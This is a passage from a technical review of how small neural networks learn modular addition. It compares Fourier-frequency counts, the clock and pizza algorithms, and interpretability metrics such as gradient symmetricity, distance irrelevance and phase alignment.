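No choice of amplitudes does better than the last row of the table. Each wave sums to zero over the p possible answers, so if the correct logit is 1, the p − 1 wrong logits add up to −1 and average −1/(p − 1). The highest wrong logit is at least this average, and equals it only if all wrong logits are the same. This requires every frequency to have the same amplitude.

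Morwani and colleagues (2024) proved a stronger result of this kind for the weights themselves in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*. The margin is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. In a network with one hidden layer, the maximum-margin solution has neurons at all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, which McCracken and colleagues also show by a different method. The proof limits the size of the weights with an unusual norm, which measures each neuron separately and adds the cubes of these measurements. The result therefore describes an ideal solution under that norm, which ordinary training with weight decay may not reach.

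*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* supports the same conclusion with ablations. With a fixed number of neurons, covering all frequencies with evenly spread phases gave the largest gap between the correct logit and the others.

### A handful or all of them

Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn every frequency. McCracken and colleagues confirmed this for moduli from 59 to 66, where there are about 30 frequencies. They also found that adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable embedding between the inputs and the first layer, reduces the number to a handful. This resolves an apparent conflict in earlier work. The transformers Nanda and colleagues studied have one hidden layer after attention, but they also have a trainable embedding, and they learn three to eight frequencies.

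McCracken and colleagues argue that the reduced number of frequencies should grow like the logarithm of the modulus. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a calculation modulo a composite number into calculations modulo its factors. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that has remainder 2 after division by 3 and remainder 4 after division by 5. Each remainder selects a set of evenly spaced candidates, called a coset, and only 14 belongs to both cosets. A number n has at most log₂ n prime factors, so a few remainders are enough to identify the answer even when n is large.

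A prime modulus has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead of exact ones. A ReLU neuron is active for a run of neighbouring numbers on the circle of frequency k, though these numbers are usually scattered along the ordinary number line. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a neighbourhood on its own circle, and adding the logits picks out the number that lies in all the neighbourhoods. They call this the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. As evidence, they report that networks trained modulo 66 tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the cosets are exact.

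Their theorem about the number of frequencies treats each logit as a sum of m equal cosines with randomly chosen frequencies. The correct logit then exceeds every other by more than δm with probability at least r if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2r)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

This gives four frequencies at n = 113, six at n = 1,009 and twelve near a million for a 50% chance of a gap above a tenth of the maximum logit. In experiments with moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, the number of frequencies in trained networks also closely followed a logarithmic curve.

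The agreement is striking, but the theorem only gives a number of frequencies sufficient for a reasonable gap. It doesn't explain why training should stop there when more frequencies would widen the gap. McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why embeddings and depth cause the reduction. The logarithmic law is best read as a well-supported empirical pattern with a plausible rationale.

### What sets the number

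Part of the answer may lie in where frequencies compete. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a lottery within each neuron. With small random initial weights, a neuron contains a little of every frequency. Let α be the size of one frequency in the neuron's input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the mismatch between the output phase and the sum of the input phases. For squared activation, early training approximately follows

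dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

The mismatch shrinks at the same time. A frequency grows faster when it is already large and well aligned, so a small initial lead widens until one frequency dominates the neuron. Different frequencies do not affect each other at this stage, and neither do different neurons.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* derives similar equations from the statistics of the training data and adds weight decay. If no frequency in a neuron grows faster than weight decay shrinks it, the neuron's weights shrink towards zero. In a test with p = 7 and 50 neurons, only about half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations correctly predicted which frequency it would be in 93% of those neurons.

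If each neuron's frequency is determined independently, the network tends to end up with every frequency. With 512 neurons each assigned one of the 56 frequencies of p = 113 at random, the probability of leaving any frequency out would be under 1%. The loss doesn't favor fewer frequencies early in training. While the weights are small, it depends on the gap between the correct logit and the average logit, which is the same for one frequency as for 56 if the total amplitude is equal.

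With a trainable embedding, all neurons receive the same set of circles, so the competition may happen once for the whole network. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) studied this case. Its standard network had p = 59, an embedding of width 128 and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Typically three to five of the 29 possible circles survived training, and the power of the others fell almost to zero.

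A circle's power in the random initial embedding predicted its survival rate well, with a correlation of 0.85. When Ding and colleagues raised the initial power of one frequency far above the rest, it survived nearly every time. Circles that grew faster or shrank more slowly in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. These circles interact, unlike the frequencies in the neuron-level theory. In equations fitted to their growth, some pairs promoted each other's growth and others suppressed it.

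Ding and colleagues then varied the conditions and counted the survivors, with 100 random trials for the comparison across moduli. Three settings changed the count:

- **Modulus.** More circles survived for larger p. The trend also held when they included non-prime moduli, from 17 to 97, though with more scatter.
- **Embedding width.** The count rose as the width increased from 16 to 128.
- **Weight decay.** Stronger decay left fewer circles. With none at all, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalise.

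The range of moduli is too narrow to distinguish logarithmic growth from other slow growth, but the number of frequencies also depends on width, so p alone doesn't determine it.

Ding and colleagues also tried to force smaller solutions. When they started training with only the strongest frequency in the embedding, others grew back and the network finished with four, never with a single circle. Starting with the two strongest frequencies gave a low loss of about 10⁻⁷, but starting with two random ones ended with at least three. They found it puzzling that one circle was not enough, since a clock needs only one in principle. One explanation is that the single-frequency solution exists but requires enormous logits because its gap is tiny.

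Weight decay complicates comparisons between architectures. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared a related quantity, the delay before generalisation in addition modulo 97. The delay first appeared to be 2.18 times as long in transformers as in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain networks without attention. Better tuning of the transformers' weight decay and learning rate reduced the ratio to 1.11. Even then, the transformers used AdamW with a weight decay of 1.0, while the MLPs used stochastic gradient descent with 0.0005. A difference in the number of frequencies between two such groups could equally come from the optimiser. The contrast between one-hot inputs and trainable embeddings is more informative because it also appears within MLPs alone.

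### A stable reference value

The table below compares both levels for p = 113. The exact solutions have equal power at each of their frequencies, and the untrained values are the random baselines from the previous section.

| Network | IPR of a neuron | IPR of the pooled spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| Exact solution, one frequency | 1 | 1 |
| Exact solution, five frequencies | 1 | 0.20 |
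| Exact solution, all 56 frequencies | 1 | 0.018 |

The neuron-level value is the same for all three solutions. The pooled value ranges from the maximum to a level indistinguishable from random weights, even though the last solution has the widest margin. A flat pooled spectrum therefore doesn't show whether a network generalises. It occurs in one-hot networks that generalise perfectly and in the networks that Ding and colleagues trained without weight decay, which didn't generalise. Even among successful runs of one design, going from three equal circles to five lowers the pooled IPR from 0.33 to 0.20 without making the network less ordered.

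Another experiment by Ding and colleagues counts against measuring the spectrum from the embedding alone. They froze the embedding at its random initial values and trained only the layers above it. Test loss was much lower with an embedding wider than p than with one slightly narrower. A random embedding has a flat spectrum, but if its width is at least p, the next layer can combine its columns into any wave. The structure then exists only in the product of the embedding and a neuron's input weights. That product is also a list of p numbers, so it is the natural choice for computing a neuron's spectrum in any network with an embedding.

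The neuron-level reference IPR of 1 has exceptions. McCracken and colleagues found weak secondary frequencies in narrow networks, which became rarer as the width increased. In very wide networks, a few neurons had half of a normal frequency. When the halved frequency is a half-integer, its power leaks into neighbouring frequencies and the IPR drops to about 1/3. Neurons beyond the first layer often combine several frequencies, so the reference value applies only to the first layer. In the theory of phase alignment, a neuron whose phases start exactly opposed never rotates into alignment, but random initial weights have zero probability of producing this case.

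Neurons with negligible weights are a more common problem. In the 2,000-neuron networks of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, weight decay shrank most neurons to almost nothing, while the few that grew were highly sparse. A plain average over neurons could therefore fall well below 1 even in a network that had learned the rule, while the power-weighted average stays close to 1 regardless of the number of frequencies.

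## Telling clock-like from pizza-like networks

An inverse participation ratio (IPR) near 1 shows that a neuron carries a single wave, but not how the network combines the waves for a and b. The clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circular embeddings, so the tests that distinguish them use the logits and their gradients instead of the spectrum. Zhong and colleagues proposed two of these tests, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance. Researchers disagree about what the results mean, because networks with different scores can have nearly the same internal geometry.

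### Adding angles and averaging points

Starting from the points at the angles w_k a and w_k b, the clock works as follows:

1. Multiply the coordinates of the two points to get the point at the sum of their angles. The product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines equals cos(w_k(a + b)), which is the first coordinate of the new point, and a similar identity gives the second.
2. For every possible answer c, take the dot product of this point with the point at the angle w_k c.

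The logit for c is

cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The pizza doesn't multiply the two points:

1. Average them. The midpoint is cos(w_k(a − b)/2) times the point at the angle w_k(a + b)/2.
2. Double the midpoint's angle, keeping its distance from the centre.
3. Take the dot product with the point at the angle w_k c, as in the clock.

This gives the logit

|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)| cos(w_k(a + b − c))

The midpoints lie inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, which is why the algorithm is called "pizza".

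The two algorithms need different nonlinear operations. The clock needs multiplication, which an attention layer can do because it computes weights from the inputs and applies them to other values computed from the inputs. The pizza needs only absolute values, and two ReLU neurons can produce one, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If t is the midpoint's angle, |cos t| − |sin t| stays within 0.17 of cos 2t, which is enough for a rough doubling. Trained networks combine many more terms. One network that Zhong and colleagues analyzed used 44 hidden units for a single circle, and their weighted sum closely followed a wave in 2t. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Zhong and colleagues checked the doubling by running the layer on every possible input, and tries to explain how the layer does it, as a form of numerical integration.

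A small example shows where the algorithms differ. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are about 51° apart on the circle. The pairs (6, 6) and (1, 4) both have the answer 5, which lies at 257.14°. The points of the first pair coincide, while those of the second are as close to opposite as any two of the seven points can be.

| | Pair (6, 6) | Pair (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the two points | 0° | 154.29° |
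| Distance of the midpoint from the centre | 1 | 0.22 |
| Direction of the midpoint | 308.57° | 128.57° |
| Direction after doubling | 257.14° | 257.14° |
| Clock: logit of 5, then of the next-best answers | 1, 0.62 | 1, 0.62 |
| Pizza: logit of 5, then of the next-best answers | 1, 0.62 | 0.22, 0.14 |

The two pairs' midpoints lie in opposite directions, but doubling brings both to the correct angle. The clock treats the pairs identically. In the pizza, the correct answer's lead is 0.38 for one pair but only 0.08 for the nearly antipodal pair, so a little noise could change the prediction.

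The pizza algorithm fails when the two inputs are exactly opposite each other on the circle, which can happen only with an even modulus. On an ordinary clock face, the pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) have different sums, but both have their midpoint at the centre. An odd modulus avoids this, but the correct logit can still be as small as sin(π/(2p)), or 0.027 for p = 59.

Networks reduce the problem by using several circles, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. The main pizza network of Zhong and colleagues used k = 17, 3 and 44 with p = 59. If these three circles have equal strength, the weakest correct logit is about 0.30 of the maximum. Such networks can also form extra circles, called accompanying pizzas, that work best on the weak pairs.

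### Gradient symmetricity

Gradient symmetricity is the average, over many triples (a, b, c), of the cosine similarity between the gradients of the logit for c with respect to the embeddings of a and b. Each gradient points in the direction in which a small change to the embedding raises the logit fastest. The cosine similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

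The ideal values of gradient symmetricity follow from the two algorithms. In the clock, differentiating the product of coordinates gives a gradient at the angle w_k(c − b) for the embedding of a, and at w_k(c − a) for the embedding of b. Both gradients have length 1, so their cosine similarity is cos(w_k(a − b)). This is 1 when a = b and −0.90 for the pair (1, 4) in the example. The cosine averages to zero over all differences a − b, so a perfect clock has a gradient symmetricity of exactly 0, whether it uses one circle or several.

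The pizza algorithm's logit depends on the two embeddings only through their average. Its gradients with respect to the two embeddings are therefore identical, and the symmetricity is 1.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the metric with two transformers. Model A, their typical pizza-like network, has constant attention, which mixes the two inputs in the same way for every pair. Model B, their typical clock-like network, has ordinary learned attention. They measured a symmetricity of 99.37% for Model A and 33.36% for Model B.

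Model A is close to the ideal. Its small shortfall may come from the architecture, which reads the answer at the second token and has a skip connection that passes on the embedding of b again, but not that of a.

Model B's score of 0.33 is far from that of an ideal clock. The metric used only 100 random triples, but the standard error for a perfect clock with one circle would be about 0.07, too small for sampling to explain the score. A network with two clock circles and one pizza circle could explain it, since the metric would average 1/3 if all three had equally strong gradients. The metric alone can't distinguish such a network from one in which every circle is intermediate between clock and pizza. However, when Zhong and colleagues left only one circle at a time in Model B's embedding, its accuracy didn't depend on a − b, which is evidence against a pizza circle.

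### Distance irrelevance

The correct logit of a pair (a, b) is the network's score for c = a + b. Distance irrelevance, q, is the average standard deviation of the correct logits within groups of pairs that share a difference a − b, divided by the standard deviation over all p² pairs. It lies between 0 and 1.

In a perfect pizza, the correct logit is |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|, which is constant within each group but differs between groups, so q = 0. In a perfect clock, every correct logit is 1, so both standard deviations are zero and q is undefined (0/0). Real clocks get a high q only because their correct logits vary a little. If this variation is random noise unrelated to a − b, q is about 0.99 for p = 59.

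| Network, p = 59 | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect clock | 0 | undefined |
| Perfect clock with random noise in the logits | about 0 | about 0.99 |
| Model B (learned attention) | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Model A (constant attention) | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Perfect pizza | 1 | 0 |

Squaring q makes it easier to interpret, because the difference a − b explains at most 1 − q² of the variance in the correct logits, and close to that if the spread is similar in every group. This upper limit is 97% for Model A and 28% for Model B.

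One weakness of the metric q is that it does not measure the size of the variation in the correct logits. If a clock's correct logits all lie between 49.9 and 50.1, but this tiny variation depends on a − b, q is near 0 and the network looks like a pizza. Dividing the standard deviation of the correct logits by their mean exposes such cases. This ratio is 0.48 for a perfect pizza with one circle and about 0.28 with three equal circles, but close to zero for a good clock.

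The other weakness is that q changes if a network adds a constant to all p logits of each input and that constant varies between inputs, even though the predictions stay the same. Subtracting each input's mean logit before computing q fixes this without changing the ideal values, because the logits in both formulas average to zero over the answers.

A more direct test is to fit both formulas to all the logits. With Model A reduced to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos(w_k(a + b − c)), the clock formula would explain about 80% by the same calculation even for a perfect pizza, so the 75% isn't evidence that Model A is partly a clock.

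### Moving from one to the other

To see what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers with designs between Model A and Model B. They replaced each attention matrix with α times the learned matrix plus 1 − α times a matrix of ones, where the attention rate α is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. One set of one-layer networks had a width of 128 and attention rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. In another set, the width also varied, from 32 to 512. All the networks used p = 59 and trained on 80% of the pairs for 20,000 epochs with strong weight decay. Zhong and colleagues excluded runs below 100% validation accuracy.

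At low attention rates, most networks with circular embeddings had the pizza's high symmetricity and low distance irrelevance. At high rates, the clock dominated. To locate the change, Zhong and colleagues labelled each run by whether its symmetricity exceeded 98%, and separately by whether its distance irrelevance was below 0.6, and fitted a logistic regression to each set of labels. The boundary was almost a straight line in attention rate and width. Wider networks became clock-like at higher attention rates.

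They attribute this trend to extra width helping the linear layers more than attention, because each attention weight remains a single number. They therefore tried a width of 1,024 with fully learned attention and, after several attempts, found a network with a symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156. This network is a pizza by their definition, so learned attention doesn't guarantee a clock.

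The regression used a cut-off of 0.6 for distance irrelevance, but the same paper gives typical ranges of 0 to 0.4 for pizzas and 0.4 to 1 for clocks, so a network at 0.5 could receive either label. Fitting a line also produces a boundary whether the change across it is abrupt or gradual, so the line alone can't establish a phase transition. Zhong and colleagues suggest that networks near the boundary may be hybrids, with some circles working as clocks and others as pizzas.

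The change also appeared with a smoother activation function, separate embeddings for the two inputs, and an added equals sign. But networks can get clock-like scores without attention. In networks with one hidden layer and no attention, placing the two embeddings side by side before the layer gave very high distance irrelevance, while adding them gave lower values. How a network combines its inputs before the first nonlinearity may matter more than whether it has attention.

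### The networks that the filter removed

For the main plots of the sweep, Zhong and colleagues included only networks whose embeddings had a circularity of at least 99.5%. Circularity is the share of a principal component's power that lies at its strongest frequency, averaged over the embedding's first four principal components (the four directions along which it varies most). Models A and B both had a circularity of about 99.8%.

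This is a Fourier sparsity test with a different summary formula. If a component's largest power share is M, its IPR lies between M² and M, so a share of 99.5% means an IPR of at least 0.99. The sweep therefore compares clocks and pizzas only after selecting for nearly maximal sparsity, and can't show whether the two differ in sparsity without that selection.

The filter also removed most of the networks that reached 100% validation accuracy. It passed 34.31% of the one-layer transformers, 9.95% of the networks with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four. In some of the networks that failed, the embedding formed a line or a three-dimensional looping curve. Non-circular networks also appeared at low attention rates. When Zhong and colleagues included all the accurate networks, the plots became noisier, but some non-circular networks still had pizza-like scores on both metrics. They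 left the algorithms of the non-circular networks for later study.

An embedding can have low circularity and still have Fourier structure. Suppose it has two perfect circles of equal strength. All four directions have the same variance, so principal component analysis (PCA) can return any rotation of them, including components that mix the two frequencies equally. Circularity is then 0.5, although the embedding has exactly two frequencies. Conversely, four components with four different frequencies would have a circularity of 1, although a circle needs a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. For a study of sparsity, the power shares of the whole embedding are a better filter, and the study should also report the networks that fail it.

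### Discs and tori

To support their claim of a shared geometry, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues group the hidden neurons by frequency and study each group as a whole. Their starting point is the simple neuron, whose input before the activation function is

cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R)

Expanding the first cosine gives cos φ_L cos(w_k a) − sin φ_L sin(w_k a), and the second expands in the same way. The input to each neuron in the group is therefore a weighted sum of four quantities, the cosines and sines of w_k a and w_k b. If the phases φ_L and φ_R are unrelated, all four are needed, so the table of neuron inputs has rank 4. The pairs (a, b) then lie on a torus, the surface formed by one circle for a and another for b.

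If the two phases agree in every neuron, the weights for a and b are equal. Only the sums cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k a) + sin(w_k b) matter, so the table has rank 2. These pairs of sums fill a disc, which is the set of midpoints in the pizza enlarged by a factor of two.

The clock's point at the angle w_k(a + b) is not a weighted sum of those four quantities, so a layer of simple neurons cannot contain it before the activation function. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as originally described, doesn't arise naturally in practice. The theorem alone doesn't establish this, because it assumes simple neurons, which excludes multiplication by attention. The conclusion also requires neurons in trained transformers to be simple, and McCracken and colleagues found that most are. In networks with one hidden layer, including both transformer designs, a single first-order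 wave fitted the inputs of the vast majority of neurons well.

The phases φ_L and φ_R in a trained network may agree only partly, and even a slight disagreement raises the rank from 2 to 4. The phase alignment ρ, defined as the magnitude of the average of exp(i(φ_L − φ_R)), instead measures agreement on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. If the neurons are equally strong and their phases are otherwise evenly spread, the first two principal components hold a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance. This share is 100% for a disc (ρ = 1) and 50% for an even torus (ρ = 0).

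The same number also affects the logits. With ReLU, a neuron's contribution to the correct logit is proportional to |cos((w_k(a − b) + φ_L − φ_R)/2)|. If all the phase differences are zero, this becomes the pizza factor |cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. If they are evenly spread, different neurons respond strongly to different input pairs, and the average over neurons is the same for every a − b. Between these cases, when the phase differences centre on zero, the correct logit is roughly proportional to 1 + (2/3) ρ cos(w_k(a − b)). A layer without explicit multiplication can therefore produce clock-like logits, as Gromov's hand-written solution does with random phases.

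### Evidence for a shared geometry

The most direct evidence comes from one pizza and one clock that Zhong and colleagues trained and released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied PCA to a group of neurons in each. In both, the first two components explained over 99% of the variance, which corresponds to a ρ above about 0.98. In a plain network that receives the embeddings side by side, four components each explained about 25%, as expected for ρ near 0. The PCA of the released clock showed a disc, but it should have shown a circle if the clock's attention layer computed the sum of the angles.

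They then trained networks of four designs: transformers with constant attention, transformers with learned attention, plain networks that add the embeddings, and plain networks that place them side by side. An appendix gives the number of trained networks as 703 for each design. For each neuron, they recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most strongly. The distribution of these pairs shows how often the two phases agree. The pairs were concentrated near a = b in both transformer designs, but not in the networks with side-by-side embeddings.

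For deeper networks, they used Betti numbers, which count the connected parts, loops and enclosed voids of a shape. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 random seeds per design and depth, the first layer of both transformers mostly gave discs, and later layers gave discs or circles. Some of the discs were errors, because the method can miss a small hole. Betti numbers also ignore how strongly a network responds to each pair of inputs.

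*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* makes the strongest version of the claim, that these networks converge to the same algorithmic and geometric solution across architectures, seeds and hyperparameters. The evidence for similar first-layer geometry is good, but it doesn't show that the networks are the same in every respect that matters.

### One algorithm or two

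Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also computed the older metrics on their own networks, using all 59³ triples for gradient symmetricity instead of a random sample. They compared designs by maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 1.41 with their type of kernel.

| Designs compared | Phase alignment | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
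| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added embeddings and learned attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Added and side-by-side embeddings | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The phase measure hardly separates the two transformer designs. Gradient symmetricity separates them clearly, by more than half the gap between the two plain designs at the extremes. The paper's table labels this a very strong difference, although its text describes the distance between the transformers as small. The separation is incomplete, as the text notes. Networks with learned attention covered a wide range on both metrics, and some were indistinguishable from networks with constant attention.

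A network can have both a disc in PCA and low gradient symmetricity. PCA describes the neurons' inputs for the p² pairs that occur, while a gradient describes how the output changes when an embedding moves slightly from its learned position. In a transformer with learned attention, such a move also changes the attention weights. Two networks can therefore have the same geometry on every real input and still respond differently to small changes in the embeddings of a and b.

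A disc is harder to reconcile with clock-like logits. If ρ is near 1 and the neurons have no biases, the correct logit should vary strongly with a − b, but Model B's distance irrelevance of 0.85 suggests that it doesn't. Using several circles wouldn't by itself raise distance irrelevance, because the correct logit in a sum of perfect pizzas still depends only on a − b. Biases could help, since they allow the later weights to respond less than proportionally to a midpoint's distance from the centre. This can't work fully at the centre, where midpoints with different answers lie close together.

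Some of the multiplication that defines the clock may also remain in transformers, but it isn't the main content of the first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in transformers with learned attention combine a simple wave with a second-order term, which is a wave in a + b. They describe attention as a nonlinearity too weak to give every neuron this term. McCracken and colleagues found more second-order waves in the later layers of deep transformers.

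The training settings differ as well. Zhong and colleagues used 512 hidden neurons at their standard width, the whole training set in every step and a weight decay of 2. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues list 1,024 hidden neurons (512 in one appendix), batches of 59 pairs and very small weight penalties, with different learning rates and penalties for the two transformers. If adding hidden neurons has the same effect as increasing overall width did in the original sweep, a larger layer would make pizzas more likely even with learned attention. These differences limit what the new training runs can show about the old ones, but they don't affect the analysis of the released networks.

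The disagreement is partly about what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare their unifying scheme to breadth-first search, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits could differ as much as those implementations do. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza by its pattern of logits instead of its exact circuit, because any symmetric weighted sum of the cosines and sines of a and b contains the factor cos(w_k(a − b)/2).

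The released clock makes it doubtful that learned attention produces a pure clock circuit. The networks are still not equivalent, because they differ in how far their correct logits depend on a − b and in how they respond to small changes in the two embeddings. "Clock-like" and "pizza-like" are useful names for the ends of the scale of dependence on a − b, but describing most networks also takes a number. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still applies the "clock" label to transformers that reduce modular multiplication to addition, with sparse spectra of 4 to 7 key frequencies at ten primes, though sparse spectra alone are equally consistent with a pizza.

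### A procedure for classifying a network

The cheapest tests come first, and the later ones help to explain a result that the earlier ones leave unclear.

1. **Accuracy and frequencies.** Confirm that the network has learned the whole table, then compute the spectrum of each neuron's input weights, multiplied by the embedding if there is one. If the spectra aren't sparse, the formulas for circles don't apply, and the network belongs in a separate category.
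2. **Size of the variation.** Subtract the mean logit of each input and divide the standard deviation of the correct logits by their mean. If the ratio is only a few percent, the network is clock-like, whatever its distance irrelevance.
3. **Distance irrelevance.** If the variation is larger, compute q and report the value itself, since published cut-offs range from 0.4 to 0.6.
4. **Gradient symmetricity.** Use all triples if possible. With separate embeddings for the two inputs, check first that they are aligned, because rotating one of them (and the weights that read it) changes the score without changing the network's answers.
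5. **Phase alignment.** Compute ρ for each frequency, or the variance share of the first two principal components. This shows whether the first layer contains a disc or a torus.

Run these tests on several seeds and at the end of training. Zhong and colleagues saw a pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with learned attention, and it gradually dissolved. When the metrics conflict, they treat distance irrelevance as the deciding test for a pizza and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out a clock. The combinations then have these readings:

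| Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Near 1 | Pizza-like logits from a network that in effect adds its inputs first |
| High | Low | Clock-like logits, from multiplication or from neurons with unrelated phases |
| Low | Low | Pizza-like logits, but the network treats a and b differently; check for a mixture of circles |
| High | Near 1 | The network adds its inputs first, but the correct logit varies mostly with a + b or with noise; the mechanism is not a clock |

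Together, the released clock and Model B suggest a pattern in which a disc appears alongside high distance irrelevance and low symmetricity. Such a network is clock-like judged by its logits, but the disc shows that its first layer does not hold the sum of the angles. When both metrics have intermediate values, they need to be calculated separately for each circle, because an average over the network cannot distinguish a mix of pure clocks and pizzas from circles that all lie in between.

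## What Fourier sparsity reads on each algorithm

Fourier sparsity is the same for a clock-like and a pizza-like network that use the same frequencies with the same strengths. A network can change gradually between clock-like and pizza-like logits while every neuron keeps an inverse participation ratio (IPR) of 1. The relationships between the neurons' phases change, but Fourier sparsity is computed from each frequency's share of the power, which contains no phase information. Trained clock-like and pizza-like networks have somewhat different spectra, but the differences come from weak additional frequencies. Formulas and numbers without a named source are direct calculations.

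### Equal embeddings give equal values

The clock and pizza algorithms start from the same circular embeddings, so a measure computed from the embedding alone gives the same value for both if the frequencies and amplitudes match. For p = 59 and three circles of equal amplitude, the pooled IPR is 0.33 and the Gini coefficient on power is 0.897 for both algorithms.

The transformer for modular multiplication in *The Discrete-Log Clock* has an embedding with four peaks and a Gini coefficient of 0.579 once the numbers are in the right order, against 0.071 in their ordinary order. In 496 of its 512 neurons, more than 85% of each neuron's Fourier energy lies at one frequency. These numbers are good evidence that the network learned a few frequencies, but a network that used the pizza algorithm with this embedding would have the same Gini coefficient.

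### A family between clock-like and pizza-like

A small extension of Gromov's hand-written network can show that the neuron-level spectrum is no better at separating the two algorithms. In this extension, all neurons square their input and have the same frequency k. As before, each neuron has input phases φ_L and φ_R and an output phase equal to their sum. The two input phases are unrelated in Gromov's solution, but here they agree to some degree ρ, while their average is spread evenly around the circle.

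Multiplying the squared input by the output wave gives nine waves, as in the earlier derivation. Six of them still cancel when summed over the neurons. If δ = φ_L − φ_R is a neuron's phase difference, the remaining three are

½ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

¼ cos(w_k(2a − c) + δ)

¼ cos(w_k(2b − c) − δ)

Averaging the last two over neurons whose phase differences centre on zero removes δ and multiplies each wave by ρ. Their sum is then ½ρ cos(w_k(a + b − c)) cos(w_k(a − b)), so the logit is proportional to

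cos(w_k(a + b − c)) [1 + ρ cos(w_k(a − b))]

With ρ = 0, the bracket is 1 and the logits are exactly those of a clock. With ρ = 1, the bracket equals 2 cos²(w_k(a − b)/2), which is the square of the pizza factor up to a constant factor. Squaring weakens the logits for nearly opposite pairs even more than the standard pizza does. Every list of weights is a pure wave for every ρ, so the IPR of each neuron is always 1, and the pooled IPR is also 1 because there is only one frequency.

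You can check this by hand with a tiny network. Let p = 7 and k = 1, and take three neurons with φ_L = φ_R = 0°, 60° and 120°. These evenly spaced phases cancel the six unwanted waves exactly. A second group copies these neurons but adds 90° to each φ_L and subtracts 90° from each φ_R, which leaves the output phases unchanged. The table gives the logit of the correct answer, 5, for a pair whose points coincide and for a pair whose points are almost opposite.

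| Neurons | Pair (6, 6) | Pair (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Three with equal phases (ρ = 1) | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Three with opposite phases | 0.00 | 2.85 |
| All six (ρ = 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The three neurons with equal phases already add correctly modulo 7, but are weak on the pair (1, 4). Adding the other three makes the logits clock-like without changing any power share. The centre of the phase differences also matters, as the middle row shows. Neurons whose phases always differ by 180° are perfectly aligned by the definition of ρ, but respond most strongly to opposite pairs. If the differences centre on μ, the bracket becomes 1 + ρ cos(w_k(a − b) + μ). Zhong and colleagues saw such a shift in a pizza network with separate embeddings for the two inputs, where the logits of one circle were near their maximum at a = 6 and b = 3 rather than at equal inputs.

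Intermediate values of ρ give intermediate logits:

| ρ | Neuron IPR | Weakest correct logit relative to the strongest | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | close to 0 | 1 |

The last column is no accident. For inputs at an angle θ = w_k(a − b), the cosine similarity between the two embedding gradients is

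(2ρ + (1 + ρ²) cos θ) / (1 + ρ² + 2ρ cos θ)

and its average over all angles is exactly ρ. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded from their experiments that gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance only identify whether φ_L and φ_R differ. For gradient symmetricity in this family, that is literally true. It isn't true of every transformer. If Model B's symmetricity of 0.33 came from phases alone, ρ would be 1/3, but the disc in the released clock implies a ρ above 0.98. The asymmetry in such a network probably comes from its learned attention.

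A network can produce clock-like logits at ρ = 0 without containing a clock, because no neuron in this family represents the point at the angle w_k(a + b). The right logits appear only when the output layer sums over many neurons. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studies a ReLU version with independent phases for a and b, and proves that its accuracy becomes perfect as the width grows. The proof also covers networks with square waves in place of some or all of the cosines. The power shares of a square wave fall off as 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on, which gives an IPR of about 2/3 for a large modulus. A neuron in a network that solves the task can therefore have an IPR well below 1 because its waves are square.

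### The sum share

A measure that separates these cases has to use the phases or the logits. A simple choice is the share of the logits' variance that depends only on a + b and c, called the sum share here. To compute it:

1. Subtract each input pair's mean logit over the answers, then each answer's mean over the pairs.
2. For every sum and every answer, average the logits of the p pairs with that sum.
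3. Divide the variance of these averages by the variance of all the logits.

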